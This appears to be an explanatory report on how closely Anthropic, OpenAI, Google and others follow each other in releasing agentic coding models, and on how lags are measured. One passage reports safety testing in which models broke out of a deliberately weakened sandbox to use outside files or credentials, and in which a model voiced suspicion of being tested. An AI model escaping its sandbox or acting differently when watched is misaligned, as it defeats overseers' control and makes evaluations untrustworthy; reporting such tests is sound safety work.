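# How closely rival AI developers follow one another in releasing agentic coding models

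## What is an agentic coding model, and who is racing to release one?

An agentic coding model is an AI model that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help. It developed from the chatbots and code-completion tools of the early 2020s, which could write a short function on request but left the programmer to paste it in, run it and find any errors. An agentic model does the whole task and returns finished changes for a person to review.

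The best-known developers of such models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train their own models and release them in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, barely a month after the previous version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic unveils new flagship AI model that's better at coding*. In November 2026, all three released a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

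### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and its software has millions of lines of code in thousands of files. A programmer pastes a customer's complaint into a coding tool and asks for a fix. The model can only take in text (and often images) and produce text. The harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions for a task, turns that text into action. When the model writes a request to search the code for "charge", the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The job consists of dozens or hundreds of these exchanges.

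The model first opens the files that handle payments and follows the calls between them. It finds that when the bank's server is slow to answer, the shop sends the payment again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second purchase. The model then writes a plan to create one reference number per order and reuse it on every attempt. Before editing anything, it writes a test that simulates a slow server, and the test fails, which confirms the diagnosis.

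It then changes the code and runs all the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an older one for refunds now fails because each refund carries the same number as the original payment, so the bank rejects it as a duplicate. The harness passes the error message to the model, which gives refunds their own numbers, and the tests run again. Once they all pass, the programmer gets the changed lines and a short explanation. Somebody should still read the changes, since tests cover only what their writers thought to check.

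The longer a job is, the more important it is for an agent to correct its mistakes. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never noticed a mistake would complete a hundred-step job without error only about 37% of the time. Developers therefore advertise self-checking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon uses extra tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, to explore a problem and check its own work, which suits it to faults that span several parts of an app, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 for jobs in which an agent runs for hours or days and catches its own errors, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*.

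Many agents can also share a job. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in one Anthropic demonstration, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. The demonstration suggests how large a job developers now aim for, though a prototype is far from a system that people could rely on.

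### How developers build one

Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. In a shorter stage, supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate worked examples. It can then write plausible code, but it has had little practice at completing whole tasks.

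Developers use reinforcement learning to give the model practice. The developer sets a task whose result a computer can check, such as fixing a real bug so that the program passes a set of tests, and has the model attempt it many times. In one common form of the method, an attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and the training program compares each score with the average for that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because every score equals the average, so developers need many tasks of the right difficulty. For Grok 4.5, Elon Musk's AI company xAI used hundreds of thousands of software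 engineering and technical tasks, according to The New Indian Express' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.

Musk described the stages of training a later model, Grok 4.8, in a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He said that pretraining was over and that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning up. The model was now in reinforcement learning, its test scores were starting to climb, and a limited rollout would follow. His engineers had also rewritten the software that runs the reinforcement learning, which had taken extra time.

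The harness is itself a product. Anthropic's is Claude Code, OpenAI's is Codex and Google's is Antigravity. A harness can also run another company's models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November. It kept Cursor's harness and still lets customers choose models from Anthropic and Google, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November but then granted a temporary extension.

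Developers and outside groups test models for safety before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also tested whether its models would break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which is a risk specific to agents that run code. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour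 in ordinary use harder to predict.

Developers often release a model in two steps, first to selected organisations only (a restricted release) and then to any paying customer or member of the public (a general release). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in early April 2026 and put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale less than three months later, on 9 June. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders on 28 October and to paying customers 13 days later, on 10 November.

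The two audiences may not get the same thing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable came with classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests. The classifiers sent questions on subjects such as hacking or biology to a weaker model or had Fable refuse them. A model can thus have two release dates and two levels of usable ability, and anyone who measures the delay between rivals has to choose which to count.

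### The companies

A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing infrastructure at the largest scale. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are the main American ones, and all four also train models. OpenAI and Anthropic train models but rely largely on other companies' data centres. Google can fund its work from advertising income, whereas OpenAI, at the end of 2025, was committing tens of billions of dollars to computing without having made a profit, according to the AFP report *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (Malay Mail, 2025).

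Anthropic's position is better documented because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It has promised to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By November its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about eleven times a year's revenue at the October rate. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

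The two groups have financial ties to each other. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, though without votes on ordinary business, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. The cloud companies also sell their rivals' models, so they can profit even when a rival has the best one. Customers can get Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which means Google earns money from a direct competitor to Carbon. Microsoft's coding service, GitHub Copilot, offers Carbon, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. It also offers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, according to Mint's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot*.

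xAI fits neither group neatly. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 and later agreed to pay $60 billion in stock for Cursor's maker, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. It competes with Anthropic in coding and also supplies it: Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from xAI and Nvidia, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, sell coding models too.

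### Why they all chose coding

The most obvious reason for the race is money. Programmers' time is expensive, and businesses already buy tools to save it. International Business Times Australia says AI companies see their biggest near-term opportunities in coding and autonomous agents. Figures for coding alone are scarce and some months old. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was more than $2.5 billion, over twice the level at the start of the year. It also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits, or saved code changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the beginning of June. Software developers were still the largest group, and about a fifth of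 users were office workers in other fields.

More recent totals cover whole companies. Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and PYMNTS put OpenAI's near $50 billion, though the two companies count sales through partners differently. The share of Anthropic's total that comes from coding can only be inferred. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for anything other than coding. At $75 a month, 90 million such users would be needed to produce $81 billion a year. Much of the money must therefore come from heavier use, most likely from coding agents, which can run overnight on a single request. Other businesses that build on Claude contribute an unknown share.

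Coding also suits the training method because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests within seconds or minutes, and can do this millions of times. A legal brief or a business plan needs an expert to judge it, and experts may disagree. Tests also let customers check much of the agent's work without redoing it.

Developers also use these models in their own work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and also ran experiments, prepared training data and automated evaluations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic told prospective investors that each version helps build the next, which continuously speeds up its work. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that this loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals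 if it fails to close the loop. If that is right, a lead in coding is worth more than the sales it brings, because it also helps a developer build its next model sooner.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than the claim. Anthropic reports that each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and a company about to sell shares has reason to choose flattering numbers. Writing code and improving AI are also partly separate skills. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic, while training Fable 5.2, held back gains in certain skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the design of language models, and that the company says agentic coding did not suffer.

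### Coding models on offer in December 2026

The three leading developers each sell a top model for the hardest work and a cheaper one for daily use. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for everyday coding, and Google expects Gemini 4 Argon to suit most software engineers better than Carbon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol, the cheaper model, came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the firm Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost.

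The November dates come mainly from TecAdmin's list. Grok 4.7 went on sale on 21 September, according to BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*. Its successor, Grok 4.8, still had no official release date on 6 December (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). The Meta and Z.ai models appear in a price comparison dated 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). "By" means that the model was already available on the date given.

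| Developer | Model | Release date (2026) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | General |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Restricted: verified organisations, and Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | By 26 October | General |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | General |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | General |
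| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October (restricted); 10 November (general) | General; a cybersecurity version remains restricted |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October | General |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 21 September | General |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | By 10 November | General |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | General |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | By 10 November | General |

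## How is the distance between two developers measured?

Models released at almost the same time, as the three leading developers' were in November 2026, can still differ widely in ability. Comparing developers therefore requires a scale of ability and a way to convert differences on that scale into time. Both choices affect the result, and sometimes they change which developer appears to be ahead.

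### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same scale at the same date. The calendar lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching it. Catch-up time is how long a rival would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on pausing AI development, distinguishes these measures because a leader that wants to pause needs to know its catch-up time, and the calendar lag can be a poor guide to it.

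Suppose developers A and B both gain 2 points a month on some index, and B trails A by a gap of 12 points. B's score today is what A's was six months ago, so the lag is six months. If A stopped today and B kept improving at the same rate, B would also take six months to catch up.

B probably could not keep up that pace, because some of its progress comes from A, through published methods, for example. Say B gains 0.5 points a month from its own research and 1.5 from A, and that the borrowed part shrinks in proportion to the gap. Once B has closed half the distance, borrowing adds only 0.75 points a month. Gan gives a formula for this case:

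catch-up time = (1 ÷ d) × ln(1 + d × gap ÷ own speed)

Here d, the share of the gap that B closes each month by borrowing, is 1.5 ÷ 12, or 0.125. The result is about 11 months, nearly twice the lag.

The gap can also change while the lag stays the same. If both developers doubled their speed and B stayed six months behind, the gap would grow from 12 points to 24. A would seem to be pulling away on a chart of scores, although B would still reach each level six months after A.

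Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it relies less on borrowing and its own research keeps accelerating. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, and took the 12 months from another group's scenario. Unlike gaps and lags, which can be calculated from published scores and dates, catch-up time can't be observed until a leader stops.

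### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle in which models learn to ace a benchmark soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

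The method resembles one that exam boards use when candidates have sat different papers. It treats each model as having one underlying ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known results. A model does not have to take every test, as long as it shares some with other models.

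If an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and both have a steepness of 1, a model with ability 2 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with ability 3 should score 95% and 73%. The improvement is 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, but the index counts it as one unit of ability in both cases.

Epoch then scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to these anchors, so a model at 160 is not a third better than one at 120. The index also covers much besides coding, such as mathematics, so a developer that concentrates on coding agents may be closer to the leader in coding than its ECI suggests.

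On a good scale, each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. This undermines the capability gap more than the calendar lag, because showing that one developer reached a level 50 days after another requires only knowing which models were above that level and when they came out. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that lag.

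Epoch publishes a confidence interval with each score, which indicates how much the score might have changed if Epoch had had a somewhat different set of benchmark results. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, with an interval from 158.43 to 170.30, and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, with an interval from 158.16 to 169.22. The 0.29-point difference between them is tiny compared with the width of either interval.

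Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Even the anchors have intervals. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150 by definition, yet its interval runs from 147.33 to 156.34. Part of the uncertainty therefore seems to be about the position of the whole scale, and an error there would move every model up or down together without changing their order.

### Who reached each level first?

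In Epoch's table as of August 2026, the gap between developers depends heavily on the score chosen for comparison. Google was the first to reach a score of 153, with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. OpenAI reached it 23 days after Google with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic reached it 79 days after Google with Claude Opus 4.6.

At a score of 154, one point higher, Google drops from first to last. OpenAI reached that score on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic followed 56 days after OpenAI, and Google followed 70 days after OpenAI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 155, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both reached the score on 5 February 2026, and Google followed 14 days later.

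The measured distance varies sharply between score levels because a developer's best score stays flat until its next release. The developer can reach a level just above that score months after reaching one just below it. The table below compares OpenAI and Anthropic at nine levels, counting only models on general release.

| ECI level | OpenAI's first model to reach it | Anthropic's first model to reach it | Anthropic's lag |
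|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 0 days |
| 156 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 42 days |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 84 days |
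| 158 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 35 days |
| 159, 160 and 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

The average over the nine levels is 46 days, which is a fairer summary than any single row. The last row is especially sensitive to the level chosen, because Fable 5 scores exactly 161.00 and would not have matched GPT-5.5 Pro at a level of 161.1.

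The result also depends on which models count. OpenAI's Pro models are separate, higher-scoring versions. Without them, OpenAI's best score in June 2026 would be GPT-5.5's 158.63, and Anthropic would be the leader at 159, 160 and 161 because its Fable 5 would have been the first model to reach those scores.

Under a stricter rule, a model would reach a level only when its whole interval lies above that level. This changes the first developer to reach 153 from Google to OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro no longer qualifies in November, because its interval starts at 150.88, and Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly misses because its interval starts at 152.53. OpenAI reached 153 with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic followed 70 days later with Opus 4.7.

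The measured lag also depends on whether a model is dated from its announcement or its release. Epoch lists two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use the version that Epoch scored. xAI's Grok 4 equalled o3's score of 147.10 on 9 July 2025, which makes the lag 201 days from the announcement or 84 from the release. Both measures leave out any time that a developer had a model before announcing it.

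Analysts can also convert a gap into time by dividing it by the usual rate of progress. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the model was 3.8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the index. Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while an internal OpenAI version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At those rates, a gap of 3.8 points equals 99 or 85 days, but Anthropic passed Gemini 3 Pro's score after 73 days.

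Converting points to time gives the wrong answer if the speed is out of date. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, in an investigation covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A point on that version therefore represents about half as much time as it used to. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used the new speed of 29 points a year to convert a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between Anthropic models into three weeks. The earlier speed would have given nearly six weeks.

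### Time horizons

METR's measure uses hours of human work instead of points. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how each model's chance of success fell as the tasks grew longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take a person 12 hours.

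Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the ratio between two of them converts into time:

lag = doubling time × log2(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A rival at 13.5 hours would be one doubling, or about 3.6 months, behind a 27-hour model, and a rival at 20 hours would be about seven weeks behind.

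Real estimates are much less precise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2, which the formula converts to a 3.6-month lead for Anthropic. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, Opus 4.6 would be a month behind GPT-5.2, and at 66 it would be a year ahead, even ignoring the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's own estimate. GPT-5.2 was also no longer OpenAI's best coding model by then, because GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on the ECI.

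The doubling time has to suit the period. METR's older estimate was seven months, and a later update implied growth of about ten times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which works out at one doubling every 3.6 months. In 2025 METR gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5 one of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). That difference represents 4.0 months of progress with the seven-month doubling time and 2.1 months at the faster rate. OpenAI released the two models 3.7 months apart, so the older rate fits that pair better.

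Horizons don't have to be measured at a 50% success rate, and customers usually want better odds. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was 25 minutes. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.5 was almost four months ahead of GPT-5 at 50% and 12 days ahead at 80%.

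The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing two frontier models with horizons of many hours than for comparing one of them with a much weaker model.

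### How benchmarks mislead

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes followers look closer than they are, since a rival with 98% seems to have matched a leader with 99% even if the leader could have solved far harder problems. METR had this problem with Opus 4.6. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to show the limit of its ability.

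Adding harder tasks to a benchmark fixes saturation but can change its scale. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its Time Horizon 1.1 update. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 but 3 hours in Lee's list from April 2026, most likely because of that update, since the model was the same. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, rescaled its Intelligence Index during 2026, so scores from June and September are not comparable, even for the same model.

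ECI scores also change over time, though less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of how outdated the models in academic papers are, gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI score of 149.9, while Epoch's August table gives 149.62. A shift of that size could put Fable 5 above or below 161. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same version of an index on the same day.

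The harness can matter as much as the model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that on some agentic tasks, differences in how testers set up and prompt a model affect results much more than differences between model versions do. Testing every model in the same harness helps isolate the model's effect, although that harness may suit one developer's model better than another's. Testing each model in its own developer's harness is closer to what customers buy, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model.

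The research firm SemiAnalysis used developers' own harnesses where it could for GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% in Claude Code, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% in Antigravity and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6% in Codex, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters also affected the order, as Astra rose from third to first when SemiAnalysis left out the three fields in which they intervened. The full result reflects the products as sold, and the reduced one is probably closer to what the underlying models can do.

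Developers who publish their own scores choose the test settings. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks on a command line, Anthropic reported a score of 66.4% for Opus 5.5, while Artificial Analysis reported 59.6%. A reader who compared Anthropic's figure with an independent score for a rival could mistake that difference of 6.8 percentage points for a lead.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar weakness. The company reported that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two models also ran at different effort settings, Astra at "xhigh"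 and Fable at its maximum.

Effort settings alone can create or remove a lead. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62. A customer who cannot afford the maximum setting does not benefit from that lead.

Even a well-run benchmark may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which top the ECI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmark horizons overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by a large and growing margin.

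OpenAI's internal figures support the first part of that argument. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

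A shorter horizon in real work would not necessarily change the distance between developers. If messy tasks cut every model's horizon to a tenth, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the lag. But the cut may well differ from model to model, and OpenAI's figures cover only the agents its own researchers use.

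## How long has a lead lasted since GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other public model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead on 29 February 2024. When Epoch AI analysed the record in July 2026, the longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Epoch counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks.

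The table below applies the same method to the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. A model takes the lead if, on release, it beats every earlier model by any margin. The table includes only public models that have a score, which leaves out Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Points above previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 |
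| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 1.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 6.0 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 2.0 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 55 |
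| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 0.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 2.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 1.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 2.3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 3.2 | 47 |
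| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | 84 by 1 September |

Like the July list, this one has 17 leaders after GPT-4 and a median lead of seven weeks. The July list ended with GPT-5.5 Pro and this one adds Fable 5, so an earlier leader presumably dropped out when Epoch recalculated its scores.

### Models lose the lead faster than developers do

OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes, so the lead moved from one developer to another only nine times. Between GPT-4 losing the lead and the release of Fable 5, OpenAI led on 662 of 831 days (about 80%), in spells of 72, 194, 216 and 180 days. Anthropic led on 124 days and Google on 45. OpenAI ended each of Google's two leads in little more than three weeks.

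The lead would have passed between developers on the same nine dates even without OpenAI's expensive Pro models, although the standard GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro by only a quarter of a point.

### Faster rivals or smaller steps?

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the shorter leads: competition has become fiercer, and each new leader improves on the last by less than GPT-4 did.

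Progress at the frontier has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In its September analysis, Epoch looked at the two kinds of model separately and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6.

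If the frontier moves twice as fast, a lead of a given size should last about half as long. Leads have shrunk much more, from 352 days to a median of 49, so smaller steps must account for much of the difference. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous generation. Five months after GPT-4's release, the best rival model was still 5 points behind. The median step since GPT-4 has been 2 points. The two largest, by o1-mini and o1, produced the two longest completed leads after GPT-4's.

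Steps are smaller partly because developers release their progress more often. OpenAI took almost 13 months to beat GPT-4's score. From August 2025 to April 2026, it set six records, which raised its best score from 150 to 161.7. If it had released all that progress at once, the step would have been nearly as large as GPT-4's.

Rivals also seem to have become faster. They took 98 days to pass o1, 103 to pass GPT-5 and 47 to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. An exception is o3, which no rival passed for 216 days according to Epoch's September scores. Epoch's August scores showed xAI's Grok 4 tied with o3 after only 84 days. The September recalculation put Grok 4 behind by 0.15 points, which added more than four months to o3's measured lead.

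### How much does losing the lead mean?

At 15 points a year, the frontier gains about 2 points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 158.95 to 164.88, or about 3 points either way. A typical new leader's margin over the old one could therefore easily be noise.

Two points is also a modest improvement in practical terms. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 2 points would lengthen a three-hour horizon to about four hours.

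The latest change of lead in the table, for example, depends on which version of Epoch's scores is used. The August scores put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5, which meant OpenAI still had the lead. Neither model had changed by September, but Epoch's recalculated scores put Fable 5 ahead by 0.77 points, which meant OpenAI had lost the lead in June.

A much stricter rule would require a new leader's whole interval to lie above the old leader's. If GPT-5's score of 150 counts as exact, the September data then contain only six changes after GPT-4:

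- GPT-4 leads for 18 months, until September 2024.
- o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro follow, with leads of 96 to 120 days.
- GPT-5.4 Pro takes over in March 2026, and no model had clearly beaten it by 1 September.

Under this rule, only Google interrupts OpenAI's lead, and Anthropic never leads. The rule probably misses some real changes, since models with overlapping intervals can still differ. Epoch expects several leads would lengthen "moderately" if it counted only statistically significant changes. A clear change of leader has therefore probably come every two to four months since late 2024. The more frequent changes in the table mostly mean that another model has caught up with the leader.

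### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

A single index also hides that different models can lead at different tasks, as they already did in 2024. *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) described an annual industry review which found that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks. OpenAI's new o1 still had an edge in reasoning.

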